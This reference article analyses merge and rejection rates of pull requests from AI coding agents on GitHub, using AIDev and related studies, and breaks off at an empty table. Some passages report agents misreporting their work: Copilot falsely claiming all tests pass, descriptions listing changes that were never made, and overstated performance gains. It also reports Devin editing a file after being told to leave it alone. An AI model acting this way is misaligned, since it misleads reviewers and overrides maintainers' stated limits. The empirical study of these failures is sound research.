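# Rejected and revised pull requests from autonomous coding agents

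## Pull requests, coding agents and what counts as a rejection

A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a software project's code, which the submitter cannot alter directly. A maintainer, someone with the right to merge changes into the project, reads the request, may discuss it or ask for revisions, and then merges or closes it. Many open-source projects and companies work this way on code-hosting sites such as GitHub. Since 2025, a large number of pull requests have come from coding agents, AI systems that plan a programming task, edit the files, run tests and submit the result with little human help. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) collected 932,791 of these agent-written pull requests, all from before August 2025.

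Maintainers close many agent pull requests and rework others before merging them. Sometimes the code fails, but sometimes it works and nobody wanted it, it does more than anyone asked, or it ignores the project's conventions. The distinction matters because more testing helps with broken code but does little for a working feature that the project would never have accepted.

### From task to outcome

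*Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) describes a small case from a repository (a project's store of code and history) named jam-dev-utilities. The page lost the user's selected view every time it reloaded. One of the project's core developers gave the problem to Copilot, GitHub's agent, which solved it in its first commit (a saved set of edits). The project runs continuous integration (CI) checks, which are automatic builds, tests and style checks, on each pull request. One check failed because the new code broke the project's formatting rules. The developer corrected the formatting, cleaned up Copilot's tests and merged the change once every check passed.

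Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* describes the mechanics behind such a case. A developer opens an issue, which is a written task or bug report, and assigns it to Copilot. Copilot creates a separate branch of the code, opens a draft pull request and starts work. It receives the issue's title, description and any comments that exist when the issue is assigned. If a colleague adds "please leave the mobile layout alone" to the issue an hour later, Copilot doesn't receive it, and the colleague has to comment on the pull request instead. An agent can therefore depart from what people want even when it has correctly read everything it received.

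According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, the agent can explore the code and run tests and linters (programs that check style and catch common errors) in its own temporary environment. Maintainers can store instructions about their standards in the repository for it to use. A session lasts at most 59 minutes, and each task produces exactly one pull request in one repository. If a task needs matching changes in two repositories, the result will be incomplete even if the agent understood the task.

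When the agent finishes, it requests a review. The project's automated workflows don't run until a person approves them, so the reviewer may be reading code that CI has not yet checked. The reviewer can ask for changes in a comment, and Copilot resumes and adds commits. In Microsoft's fluentui repository, for example, a contributor asked Copilot to migrate a set of interface tests, and the first commit failed CI. Copilot wrongly replied that it had resolved the issue and that all tests were passing. After several more rounds, the contributor accepted the pull request with two integration checks still failing.

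A merged pull request may still have needed changes after it was submitted. Developers added commits to about a quarter of the 6,819 accepted agent pull requests that Cynthia and colleagues examined. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, counted only visible involvement by reviewers and found it in 15.4% of 364 merged pull requests. In half of those, the agent revised its work after feedback, and in the other half a reviewer made the commits. The repairs often concerned missing tests, CI configuration or the repository's conventions, and rarely the code's core function. A pull request counts as revised if the agent or a person changed it between submission and merge.

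A rejected pull request is one that somebody closed without merging, whatever the reason. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* and leave out pull requests that are still open. The definition can count merged work as rejected, because a maintainer can copy the commits into the project by hand and then close the pull request, which GitHub will show as closed and unmerged. In *An Exploratory Study of the Pull-based Software Development Model*, Gousios, Pinzger and van Deursen (2014) read 350 apparently unmerged pull requests and found that maintainers had merged 19% of them.

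### Who asked for the change

The developer in the jam-dev-utilities case requested the change and could merge it. If Copilot had built the wrong thing, it would have misread that developer, who was the authority on what the request meant.

An outsider, by contrast, can submit work that nobody on the project asked for. On GitHub anyone can copy a public project, run an agent on the copy and offer the result to the original. Suppose an outsider tells an agent to add a dark colour theme to a program whose maintainers decided years ago to support only one theme. The agent builds it competently, but the maintainers close the pull request. The agent understood its user correctly, but the user misjudged the project. In a case like this, "intent" has to mean the project's intent, and a rejection shows only that the proposal didn't match it. Whether the agent should have looked for the old decision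 before writing any code is a separate question from whether it followed its instructions.

Large datasets mix these two situations. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) identified agent pull requests by the traces agents leave: a branch name beginning with "codex/" or "copilot/", a bot account as author, or a line crediting Claude as co-author. Such a trace is good evidence that an agent did the work, but it doesn't show whether the project wanted the work done.

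Cynthia and colleagues found that in 6,337 of their 6,819 accepted pull requests (93%), the same developer had assigned the task to the agent and merged the result. That figure probably overstates the share of insiders among agent users generally. It covers only accepted work, and the sample excludes people who had opened no pull requests before 2025 and anyone who worked on agent pull requests in more than one repository. Those two groups probably submit most of the unsolicited proposals.

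### What a rejection can show

A rejection is good evidence of a misreading when the person who closes the pull request explains what the agent got wrong. In *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026) quote a reviewer whose comment began, "I think it's confused because", and class the change as based on an incorrect understanding of the requirements. A reader can check that diagnosis by comparing such a comment with the original request.

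Most rejections are not so clear. Peralta and colleagues inspected 353 rejected agent pull requests from repositories with at least 500 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity). They found a clear failure by the agent in 35.7%. Another 31.2% were closed for workflow reasons, such as duplication, inactivity or submission in the wrong place, and the remaining 33.1% had no visible reason. The researchers identified agent failures by looking for failing checks, failing tests or a reviewer's remark that the change did not work. These are signs of broken code at least as much as of misunderstanding, so the 35.7% is not a count of misread requests.

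A closed pull request for routine maintenance may not have been rejected on its merits. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examines files that configure servers and cloud services, where agents often propose upgrading a component. Many of the upgrades that weren't merged were closed by automated cleanup or replaced by another pull request. In one breakdown of closures, 27 had no available reason and 12 were replaced. Only 6 followed failing checks or objections to the approach, and 4 were explicitly about an agent having done the work.

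People also open pull requests they never mean to merge. Cynthia and colleagues mention a developer who asked Copilot to draft an experimental class structure, looked at the first output, cancelled the operation and closed the pull request. That pull request counts as a rejection in any dataset that classifies pull requests by status alone.

Research on agents' conversations with their users faces the same problem of evidence. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions, counts an unrequested action as misalignment only if the developer visibly pushes back. This cautious rule will miss users who were annoyed but kept quiet. The alternative is to guess what people wanted from what they did not write, which is also the risk in interpreting a pull request closed without comment.

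### Five groups of reasons

Researchers have sorted rejections in many ways, and their categories do not match. This reference uses the five groups below, which are its own and are broad enough to cover the categories of different studies. The example for all five is an invented task in which somebody asks an agent to fix a calendar program that loses the time zone whenever a user exports an event.

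Code is defective if it fails, breaks something else or is incomplete. For example, the agent's patch writes the time zone correctly for ordinary events, but the program now crashes on all-day events, which have no time zone.

Wrong or unrequested changes include solutions to the wrong problem, features the project does not want, ignored instructions, and pull requests that are too large or mix several purposes. The code in them may contain no errors. For example, an agent might fix the import function when the bug was in the export function, or fix the export function but also redesign the settings page.

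Project conventions cover a project's design, style, tests, documentation and rules for contributors. Here the agent fixes only the export, but it adds a second date library to the program and omits the test that the contribution guide requires.

The "circumstances" category covers events that have little to do with the merits of the change. For example, another contributor's fix may have been merged the day before, an automatic rule may have closed the pull request for inactivity, or the agent's service may have gone down partway through. The category also includes experiments. Nakashima and colleagues give an example in which the pull request's author explained, "Just an experiment to see how copilot would handle this."

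"No stated reason" means that the record contains no explanation for the closure, as when a maintainer closes the calendar patch after three days without comment. The cause could be any of those already described. Dividing the unexplained cases among those causes in the same proportions as the explained ones would assume that people are equally likely to explain every kind of refusal.

Some cases fit two groups. A failed CI check usually indicates defective code, but the check that failed in jam-dev-utilities was about formatting, which is a convention. A reviewer who prefers another design may be defending the project's architecture or pointing out that the agent solved a different problem from the one in the issue. Most cases of misread intent, in the sense relevant here, are wrong or unrequested changes. Some are breaches of convention, where the agent missed something that the project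 wants but the task did not spell out.

### Rejected pull requests before agents

Maintainers rejected human contributors' pull requests for much the same reasons long before coding agents existed. When Gousios and colleagues classified their 350 unmerged pull requests, they attributed 53% to the difficulties of distributed work. People were changing the same code at the same time, had misjudged the project's direction, or did not know its procedures. Only 13% failed because reviewers found an error in the implementation. The table sorts their categories into the five groups. Its last column recalculates the shares after removing the 19% that maintainers had in fact merged.

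| Group | Categories in Gousios and colleagues, with their shares | Share of all 350 | Share of true rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective code | Incorrect implementation 13%, failed tests 1% | 14% | 17% |
| Wrong or unrequested change | Deferred 8%, superfluous 6% | 14% | 17% |
| Project conventions | Process not followed 9% | 9% | 11% |
| Circumstances | Superseded 18%, conflict with parallel work 5%, obsolete 4%, duplicate 2% | 29% | 36% |
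| No stated reason | Unknown 15% | 15% | 19% |

Two of these placements are debatable. "Incorrect implementation" included code that did not follow project standards, so the share for defective code is, if anything, too high. "Deferred" means that the project postponed the change for further investigation. The table follows Gousios and colleagues in grouping deferred changes with contributions that had misjudged the project's direction, but they could just as well count as circumstances. Wrong or unrequested changes would then fall to 7% of true rejections and circumstances would rise to 46%, while defective code would still be a minority.

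*Almost There* (Steinmacher, Pinto and colleagues, 2018) surveyed people who had tried to contribute to one of 21 popular projects but had never had a pull request accepted there. Among the 335 respondents, the most common explanation was that other work had duplicated or superseded the contribution (52 mentions), followed by a mismatch with the team's vision or opinion (45) and the change not being needed (37). Side effects had 12 mentions and missing tests 11. The researchers also read 263 of the pull requests and again found duplication to be the most common reason. The 21 project members who answered a separate survey put unneeded changes first and failure to follow guidelines second.

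Of the contributors who attributed their rejection to duplication, 13% disagreed with the decision, compared with 60% of those who attributed it to a mismatch of vision. Competent people often disagree about whether a change is wanted, and a label such as "unrequested" reflects the view of the people who can merge it.

These older figures are a useful but imperfect baseline for agents. Everyone in the study by Steinmacher and colleagues was an outsider to the project, and outsiders are the most likely to duplicate work in progress or misjudge what a team wants. A maintainer who runs an agent on their own project already knows what is in progress and what the team wants. If agent pull requests from insiders still failed mainly because nobody wanted the change, the cause would have to be something other than unfamiliarity with the project, perhaps how the maintainer worded the task or how the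 agent interpreted it.

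## Merge rates of 33,596 agent pull requests

Researchers have published merge rates of 43%, 55% and 68% for GitHub Copilot's pull requests in 2025. They calculated all three correctly from AIDev, but divided by a different set of pull requests each time. Merge rates are the main large-scale evidence on how projects receive agents' work, but they need careful interpretation before they can support claims about broken code or misread intent.

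### How AIDev finds agent pull requests

Li and colleagues assembled AIDev by searching GitHub for pull requests from five agents. They identified OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot and the code editor Cursor by branch names, Cognition's Devin by a bot account, and Anthropic's Claude Code by its co-author line. By 22 June 2025 they had 456,535 pull requests, and less than six weeks later they had about twice as many.

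Most research uses a curated part of the dataset containing 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars. Li and colleagues also collected the comments, reviews and commits for these pull requests, and used a GPT model to label each one by purpose, such as bug fix or documentation. The star threshold excludes more than 96% of the full dataset. For *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) built a separate dataset of about 110,000 pull requests and found most agent work in repositories with very few stars. The curated part therefore covers fairly well-known projects and leaves out the lesser-known ones where people mostly use agents.

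The searches miss agent work that leaves no trace. If a developer runs Claude Code on their own machine, deletes the co-author line and opens the pull request by hand, the work looks human, so the "human" pull requests in these comparisons probably include some agent work. The searches can also mistake human work for an agent's, since somebody repairing a text editor could name a branch "cursor/blink-rate" without using any agent. The data include only the five agents, although a later snapshot adds Google's Jules. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses that snapshot, which holds 2.7 million agent pull requests.

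### Three ways to count

Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, 2026) divided each agent's merged pull requests by the total it had opened. Nakashima and colleagues excluded pull requests that were still open. Pinna, Gong and colleagues (*Comparing AI Coding Agents*, 2026) also excluded them, and kept a closed pull request only if someone other than its creator had reviewed or commented on it and the project had one of two permissive licences. The table gives all three rates. Its totals for closed pull requests and its last row are calculated from the published counts.

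| Agent | Opened | Closed | Merged | Merged, of all opened (Ehsani and colleagues) | Merged, of closed (Nakashima and colleagues) | Merged, of closed with a comment or review (Pinna and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,799 | 20,993 | 18,004 | 82.6% | 85.8% | 77.9% |
| Copilot | 4,970 | 3,891 | 2,139 | 43.0% | 55.0% | 68.0% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 4,673 | 2,595 | 53.8% | 55.5% | 61.6% |
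| Cursor | 1,541 | 1,347 | 1,005 | 65.2% | 74.6% | 74.5% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 380 | 271 | 59.0% | 71.3% | 71.9% |
| All five | 33,596 | 31,284 | 24,014 | 71.5% | 76.8% | 69.3% |
| All except Codex | 11,797 | 10,291 | 6,010 | 50.9% | 58.4% | 66.0% |

Copilot had opened 4,970 pull requests when the data collection stopped. People had merged 2,139 and rejected 1,752, and the other 1,079 were still open. Calculating the merge rate as a share of all 4,970 counts every open pull request as a failure. Using only the 3,891 closed ones raises Copilot's rate by 12 points. Devin had only 154 open pull requests, so its rate barely changes. Copilot trails Devin by almost 11 points under the first method and is practically level with it under the second.

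Neither method gives the share that people would eventually merge. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, noticed that the last closing event in the curated data falls less than four hours after the last pull request was opened, so maintainers had little time to decide on anything submitted in the final days. Leaving out the open cases over-represents quick decisions, which may differ from slow ones. If maintainers later rejected all of Copilot's open pull requests, its final merge rate would be 43.0%, and if they merged all of them it would be 64.7%. For Codex the range is 82.6% to 86.3%. Codex is ahead of Copilot whatever happened to the open pull requests, but the order of Copilot and Devin is uncertain.

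Codex dominates the combined merge rate because it opened 65% of the pull requests. Nakashima and colleagues report that 82.6% of 6,149 closed pull requests by human authors were merged. The rate for all five agents together is 76.8%, about 6 points lower. Without Codex it is 58.4%, 24 points lower. Codex alone is slightly above the human rate. The gap between agents and people in this dataset therefore depends mostly on the mix of agents. The human and agent pull requests also come from different people doing different work. A comparison of Claude Code and human pull requests from the same authors partly avoids this problem.

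Pinna and colleagues' filter removes 91% of Codex's pull requests but only 56% of Copilot's, and it narrows the gap between their merge rates from 31 points among closed pull requests to 10. Part of this may come from how the agents use accounts. As Russo explains, Copilot and Devin work through bot accounts, while the other three use the account of the developer who started them. When a developer comments on a Copilot pull request they started, the comment therefore comes from a different account and the pull request passes the filter. The same comment on a Codex pull request comes from the account that opened it and doesn't count.

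Many of the merges that the filter removes were very quick. Russo found that 57.7% of all merged agent pull requests in the curated data had been merged within six minutes of opening. Merged pull requests that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran (2026), in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects*, found no review comments on 98.2% of Codex's pull requests. A merge after five minutes with no comment is weak evidence that anyone other than the developer who opened the pull request wanted the change, though that developer may have read the code carefully beforehand.

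Developers can also unintentionally inflate an agent's merge rate by discarding its bad attempts before opening a pull request, since those attempts never enter the data. Copilot opens a draft pull request before it starts work, so its abandoned attempts stay visible. Some of Copilot's low merge rate could come from this difference rather than from the quality of its code.

### Tasks and repositories

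Merge rates vary widely by task. In the table below, the rates for individual agents come from Rahman and colleagues. The combined rates come from Ehsani and colleagues, except the one for features, which is calculated from the individual agents' rates. All the rates count open pull requests as unmerged.

| Task | Pull requests | All five | Codex | Cursor | Claude Code | Devin | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
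| Documentation | 3,887 | 84% | 92% | 74% | 75% | 71% | 61% |
| CI configuration | 411 | 79% | 86% | 94% | 80% | 61% | 63% |
| New features | 14,450 | 71% | 81% | 60% | 57% | 54% | 38% |
| Bug fixes | 8,106 | 64% | 82% | 68% | 57% | 43% | 42% |
| Performance | 340 | 55% | 68% | 46% | 67% | 35% | 27% |

Claude Code's rates for CI configuration and performance rest on five and three pull requests, so they mean very little.

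Documentation may have a higher merge rate than performance improvements because agents are better at it, but a maintainer can also check a paragraph of documentation by reading it, and a mistake in it won't crash the program. Pinna and colleagues mention laxer review of documentation as another possible explanation. They call task type a dominant factor because the 29-point gap between routine maintenance and performance work in their filtered data exceeds most of the differences between agents. That claim is harder to support in the unfiltered data, where Copilot and Codex are 31 points apart on documentation and 40 points apart on bug fixes.

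Performance work is also one of the few areas where researchers can check merge decisions against results, because they can test whether a program runs faster. Qi and colleagues identified 1,262 performance problems that agents had tried to fix, and found that projects had merged 57% of the closed fixes. In one merged fix, Devin reported cutting a calculation in the scheduling program Cal.com from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds. One maintainer suggested a stricter test and another approved the change. The project merged it 1.1 hours after Devin submitted it, and nobody reported repeating the measurement.

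The researchers then ran some of the fixes. Of 23 rejected fixes they could run, only 6 delivered the claimed improvement. Of 30 merged fixes, 18 met the researchers' standard, 3 improved speed by less than the agent had claimed, and 9 brought no significant gain or made things worse. Fourteen of the merged fixes also changed the program's behaviour on inputs the tests didn't cover. The samples are small, and the researchers ran the rejected fixes mostly on workloads that an agent had built. Still, the results suggest that a merge is better evidence that a project wanted a change than that the change works.

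Merge rates also vary widely with the project receiving the pull request. In Qi and colleagues' data, the merge rate for performance fixes was 33% in repositories that had previously merged a small share of the agent's other pull requests and 84% in those that had merged a large share. The researchers found no comparable difference between merged and unmerged fixes in the kind of inefficiency addressed, the agent's description of the fix or its tests, though merged fixes deleted a larger share of the lines they changed.

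Such differences between projects make it hard to rank agents. Russo found that only 8.3% of the curated repositories had received pull requests from more than one of the five agents, so comparing two agents mostly means comparing two sets of projects. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) tried to correct for this in 309 Python repositories. Their statistical model gives each repository its own baseline and estimates how often each agent would succeed in an average one. The adjustment lowered Codex's merge rate from 91% to 73.5% and raised Claude Code's from 79% to 84.3%. The difference between the adjusted rates isn't statistically significant, so the model doesn't establish that Claude Code is better, but it does suggest that much of Codex's apparent lead reflects where people use it.

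### Size, files and failed checks

Ehsani and colleagues also compared merged and unmerged pull requests using logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an outcome change with each of several measurements. Pull requests that changed more lines, changed more files or failed more CI checks were less likely to be merged. These three relationships were statistically significant, but those for review comments and the amount of revision during review were not.

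Each additional failed check was associated with about 15% lower odds of merging. Odds are the chance of merging divided by the chance of not merging, so this is not a drop of 15 percentage points. A pull request with a 71.5% chance of merging has odds of about 2.5 to 1. With one more failed check, the odds are about 2.1 to 1, or a 68% chance. With three more instead of one, the chance is about 61%.

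The effect of size is much weaker in the regression. Ehsani and colleagues write that each extra line lowers the odds of merging by about 1%, but they misread their own coefficient, which implies a reduction of about 0.3% per thousand lines. For files, it implies about 0.1% per file. A few very large pull requests can flatten such a relationship, so comparing merged and unmerged pull requests directly is more useful. In a random pair of one merged and one unmerged pull request, the unmerged one is larger about 58% or 59% of the time. The relationship also seems to hold for individual agents. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites an analysis by Destefanis and colleagues that found larger changes merged less often for every agent.

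Failed checks are the best sign of defective code among these measurements, but a check can fail over formatting, as it did in the jam-dev-utilities case. Some failed checks may also be a result of the rejection rather than a cause of it. Ehsani and colleagues recorded the checks on the last commit, and once a maintainer has decided against a change, nobody has much reason to fix what is still failing.

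Size is even weaker evidence of overreach. Overreach means doing more than was asked, and a line count doesn't include the request. An agent asked to rename a function that appears in 300 files will produce an enormous pull request that is entirely within scope. If it is asked to correct a spelling mistake and also changes a default setting, it has overreached, even though the whole change is two lines long.

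Large changes can also fail for reasons other than overreach. They contain more places for an error and are more likely to conflict with somebody else's work. They take longer to read, so a busy maintainer may put them off until they are out of date. New features tend to need more code than spelling corrections, and maintainers are choosier about features. Each of these would produce a correlation between size and rejection, as overreach would, and Ehsani and colleagues' regression doesn't include the task, the agent or the repository.

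A pull request that slightly oversteps its scope can also be merged. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues describe one in which Devin edited a file that the maintainer of the instructor project wanted left alone. The maintainer wrote, "Don't edit this file at all". Devin's next revision still contained some of the edits, and the maintainer had to ask again before merging. Devin clearly misjudged the scope, but the pull request counts as a success in a merge rate and would barely affect a regression on size.

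To measure overreach properly, researchers would need to compare the change with the original request, which is often missing. Li and colleagues recorded 4,923 links between pull requests and issues in the curated data, so at most 15% of the pull requests have a written task attached. For the others, the instructions may exist only in a developer's private conversation with the agent.

### Descriptions that do not match the code

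Nearly every pull request has a description written by the agent, which can be compared with the code even without the request. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for 23,247 closed pull requests from the curated data.

The researchers scored how well each pull request's description matched its changes, from 0 to 1. Forty percent of the score depends on whether the agent changed the kinds of file that the description mentions. For example, the score falls if the description mentions tests but the change contains no test file. Another 30% depends on whether the length of the description suits the amount of code, and the last 30% on whether its wording suits the type of task. To choose a cutoff, two of the researchers judged the match by hand in 600 pull requests. They classed anything below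 0.61 as a serious mismatch.

The method found 406 serious mismatches, or 1.7% of the total. By the researchers' own judgements, about a quarter of the pull requests it flagged were not serious mismatches, and it missed nearly half of the serious mismatches. The 1.7% is therefore a rough estimate. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for Copilot.

The researchers sorted 432 partial and serious mismatches into eight types. In 45.4%, the description listed changes the agent hadn't made. In 22.0%, it left out significant changes. In another 18.8%, it was placeholder or boilerplate text. The remaining five types made up about 14%.

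Projects merged 28.3% of the pull requests with serious mismatches, compared with 80.0% of the others. Copilot accounts for much of this gap. It wrote 234 of the 406 mismatched pull requests, and projects merged only 8 of those 234. Without Copilot, the merge rates are 62% and 82%, and the gap falls from 52 points to 20. Gong and colleagues still found the relationship after controlling for the agent, the task and the size of the change, but the overall rates make it look stronger than it is for most agents.

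Copilot tends to open a draft first, which may explain many of its mismatches. A session that stops early can leave a plan with little or no code. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that a change isn't empty and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". A maintainer who closes an empty draft is clearing away unfinished work, so the closure is weak evidence that the agent misread the intent or falsely claimed the code was finished.

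About 95 of the 432 cases are descriptions that leave out significant changes. These are closer to overreach, since a maintainer who reads one may not expect what is in the code. But the agent could have followed its instructions exactly and described the result badly, and an accurate description can accompany a feature that nobody requested.

### Merge rates in 2026

The curated data end in the summer of 2025, and both the agents and the ways people use them have changed since then. To look for a trend, Mazloomzadeh and colleagues followed their Python repositories until 20 November 2025. They divided the time between the first and last agent pull requests in each repository into four equal quarters, so a quarter might last a few days in one project and over a month in another. The adjusted merge rates were 65.4%, 63.7%, 68.2% and 67.7%. These differences are small and not statistically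 significant, so they give little support to the researchers' suggestion that agents had come to understand the projects better by the third quarter. Human merge rates also stayed nearly flat, between 84% and 86%.

The main figures for 2026 are from Amplifying, which tracks agents' public work on GitHub. It waits some days before counting so that recent pull requests have time to merge. The table compares three of its readings with the AIDev rates. The June figures are from Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026), the August figures from its *Coding Agents Index* (2026), and the December figures from its *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026).

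| Agent | AIDev, 2025, of all opened | June 2026 | August 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 91.5% | 92% | 91.1% |
| Codex | 82.6% | 87.1% | 87.5% | 84.7% |
| Copilot | 43.0% | 80.5% | 68.4% | 67.6% |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 66.4% | 64.6% | not given |
| Devin | 53.8% | 61.3% | 60.3% | not given |
| Jules | not covered | 43.3% | 47.9% | not given |

Some of Claude Code's 32-point rise may reflect real improvement, but the AIDev column covers only repositories with more than 100 stars, while the tracker covers public GitHub as a whole. Amplifying's *Methodology* warns that its rates include developers merging their own work in projects where they are the only contributor. These developers are unlikely to reject a change as unwanted, since they asked for it. The tracker also misses private repositories and projects that switch off the agents' signatures.

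The mix of agents has also changed. Claude Code wrote 459 of AIDev's 33,596 curated pull requests. In one week in late November 2026, about 1.9 million public pull requests carried Claude Code's mark, compared with 286,000 for Codex. A combined merge rate from 2025 gives Codex nearly two-thirds of the weight, so it no longer describes the agents that maintainers usually encounter.

Amplifying also examined 268 merged agent pull requests from 30 July to 28 August 2026, all from repositories that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars. A person other than the author had reviewed 44% of them. The share was 55.7% in a similar sample of 230 from May and June, but the two samples contain different agents, so the difference isn't good evidence of a decline. The share varied more between agents. In the August edition of its index, Amplifying found human review on 79.5% of Copilot's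 merged pull requests, 44.4% of Claude Code's and 32% of Codex's. The two agents with the highest merge rates in that group had less human review than Copilot.

The share of Copilot's merged pull requests that received any review is uncertain. Amplifying's *GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports that 78,769 (68.2%) of the 115,560 Copilot pull requests opened between 10 August and 4 October 2026 were merged. Only 4.2% of those merged had any review record, including reviews by bots. On the same page, human reviewers appear on 64.2% of a much smaller sample of Copilot's merged pull requests, and on 80.5% of those from the more substantial repositories. The smaller sample may be very unrepresentative of Copilot's work, or one of the two methods may be missing reviews. The 4.2% comes from far more pull requests, but the smaller sample shows whether a reviewer was a person, which matters more for judging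 whether anyone independent looked at the change.

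## Claude Code pull requests compared with human ones from the same authors

In AIDev, the agent and human pull requests came from different people doing different work. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) removed much of that difference in *On the Use of Agentic Coding* by comparing 567 Claude Code pull requests with 567 that the same developers had submitted to the same repositories with no sign of the agent. The sample covers 157 open-source projects. The researchers also read every rejected Claude Code pull request and the later commits on the merged ones, so their data include faults that were repaired as well as those that led to rejection.

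### Matching by author and repository

Claude Code adds the line "Generated with Claude Code" to the pull request descriptions it writes. The researchers searched for that line in GitHub repositories with at least ten stars, from 24 February 2025, when Anthropic released the agent, to 30 April 2025. They found 797 pull requests and dropped 54 that were still open. For each developer in each repository, they then drew as many human pull requests as agent ones. Those nine weeks had too few human pull requests, so they went back as far as April 2024. They still had to drop 176 agent pull requests that had no human counterpart.

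Each developer contributes the same number of Claude Code and human pull requests, in the same project, so neither the developer's reputation nor the project's merge rate can explain much of a difference between the two groups. Without this matching, both could skew the comparison, because a well-known maintainer's pull request is more likely to be merged than a stranger's, and some projects merge nearly everything they receive.

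Matching by author can't control for the task, because developers choose which jobs to give to Claude and which to do by hand. If a developer tries out half-formed ideas with Claude and writes urgent fixes by hand, Claude's merge rate will be lower even if its code is just as good. The merged pull requests show some division of labour. Work on tests appeared in 18.8% of the agent pull requests and 4.5% of the human ones, and restructuring of existing code appeared in 24.9% and 14.9%, respectively. Bug fixes made up 31% of each group, and new features about 27%.

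As in AIDev, the "human" group may include some unmarked AI work, and developers may have corrected Claude's code before submitting it. Both would make the groups look more alike than they are. The 176 dropped pull requests came from people with too few human pull requests in the same repository, probably including newcomers and developers who had handed nearly all their work to the agent. With fewer newcomers, the matched sample probably underrepresents the unsolicited proposals that Claude Code's users sent.

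### Merge rates and revisions

| | Claude Code | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 475 of 567 (83.8%) | 516 of 567 (91.0%) |
| Median time to merge | 1.23 hours | 1.04 hours |
| Merged with a single commit | 261 (54.9% of merged) | 302 (58.5% of merged) |
| Median number of later commits, if any | 2 | 2 |
| Median lines changed later, relative to the first commit | 94.3% | 121.1% |

The seven-point gap in merge rates is statistically significant, but part of it may be due to when the pull requests were made. Only 238 of the human pull requests date from the same weeks as the agent ones, and projects merged 87.0% of those, which implies a rate of about 94% for the older ones. Claude Code's merge rate is about three points below the rate for human work from the same weeks, a difference that could easily be chance in samples of this size. Watanabe and colleagues call the 87.0% comparable to the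 rate for all the human pull requests and conclude that the longer window did not bias their results, but limiting the comparison to the same weeks removes more than half of the gap. However, this smaller comparison no longer contains equal numbers from each developer. It is therefore uncertain whether projects treated Claude Code's work much differently from its users' own.

The difference in revisions is smaller still. Slightly more than half of the merged pull requests in each group had a single commit, and the difference between the groups is not statistically significant. The researchers also found no significant difference in the number of later commits or in the number of files or lines changed. In the median revised agent pull request, the later commits changed almost as many lines as the first commit.

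The researchers treated the first commit as the submission and every later one as a revision. A developer who makes three commits and then opens the pull request therefore appears to have revised it twice before anyone else has seen it. The count also misses revisions when a developer rewrites the first commit after a reviewer's complaint and leaves only one commit in the record. This loose definition is probably one reason why the share of merged agent pull requests with revisions, 45.1%, is so far above the quarter that Cynthia and colleagues found in AIDev, where they counted only commits by developers.

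### Several purposes in one pull request

Two of the researchers labelled 213 of the merged agent pull requests and 221 of the merged human ones by purpose, using ten labels such as bug fix, new feature, test and documentation. They gave more than one label to 85 of the agent pull requests (39.9%) and 27 of the human ones (12.2%).

Tests may explain much of the agent's higher share of mixed pull requests, which could otherwise suggest that it did more than people asked. The most common combinations were a new feature with tests (9.0%), restructuring with tests (7.7%) and a bug fix with tests (7.7%). Only 40 of the 213 agent pull requests had the test label, so these pairings account for at most 47% of the 85 mixed ones. Many projects require a test with every fix, so an agent that supplies one is following a convention. If a developer fixes a bug by hand and leaves out the test, the pull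 request gets a single label, which makes the human group seem more focused.

Other combinations are closer to overreach. *Refactoring Runaway* (2026) examines tangled refactoring, which is restructuring mixed into another kind of change. For example, a coding agent asked to fix one fault may also rename functions or reorganise a neighbouring file. This unrequested restructuring may be harmless or even an improvement, but a reviewer has to work out which altered lines fix the fault and which only restructure code. The paper suggests that agents pick up this habit from the open-source code used to train them, because human developers often do the same.

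Watanabe and colleagues labelled only merged pull requests, including all 85 agent ones with mixed purposes, so they can't show that mixing purposes leads to rejection. They nonetheless advise developers to split large, mixed work into smaller submissions, and some evidence from Copilot supports this advice. *What Makes a GitHub Issue Ready for Copilot?* (2025) compares written tasks assigned to Copilot and associates narrow scope, concrete steps and implementation guidance with a higher merge rate. Narrow tasks are also easier, which may partly explain the higher merge rate. The finding also concerns the scope of the request, which doesn't determine whether the agent stays within it.

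The agent pull requests were also larger, adding a median of 48 lines against 24 for the human ones, although both groups deleted about the same number of lines and changed a median of two files. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that individual commits made with agents were larger than those by people alone. Extra tests probably explain some of the added lines, and longer code for the same job may explain others.

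The widest gap was in description length, with a median of 355 words for Claude Code's pull requests and 56 for the human ones. A long description can help a reviewer understand the change, but it also takes longer to read and check. Counts of commits or lines don't include that time, so the two groups may require different amounts of review effort even when their revision counts are equal.

### The 92 rejections

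The researchers looked for the reason each of the 92 Claude Code pull requests was rejected. They started with categories from an earlier study of rejected restructuring work and added new ones where those did not fit. The table shows counts calculated from their percentages, sorted into the five groups, with an extra row for one ambiguous case.

| Group | Categories in Watanabe and colleagues, with their counts | Rejections | Share of the 33 with some explanation |
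|---|---|---|---|
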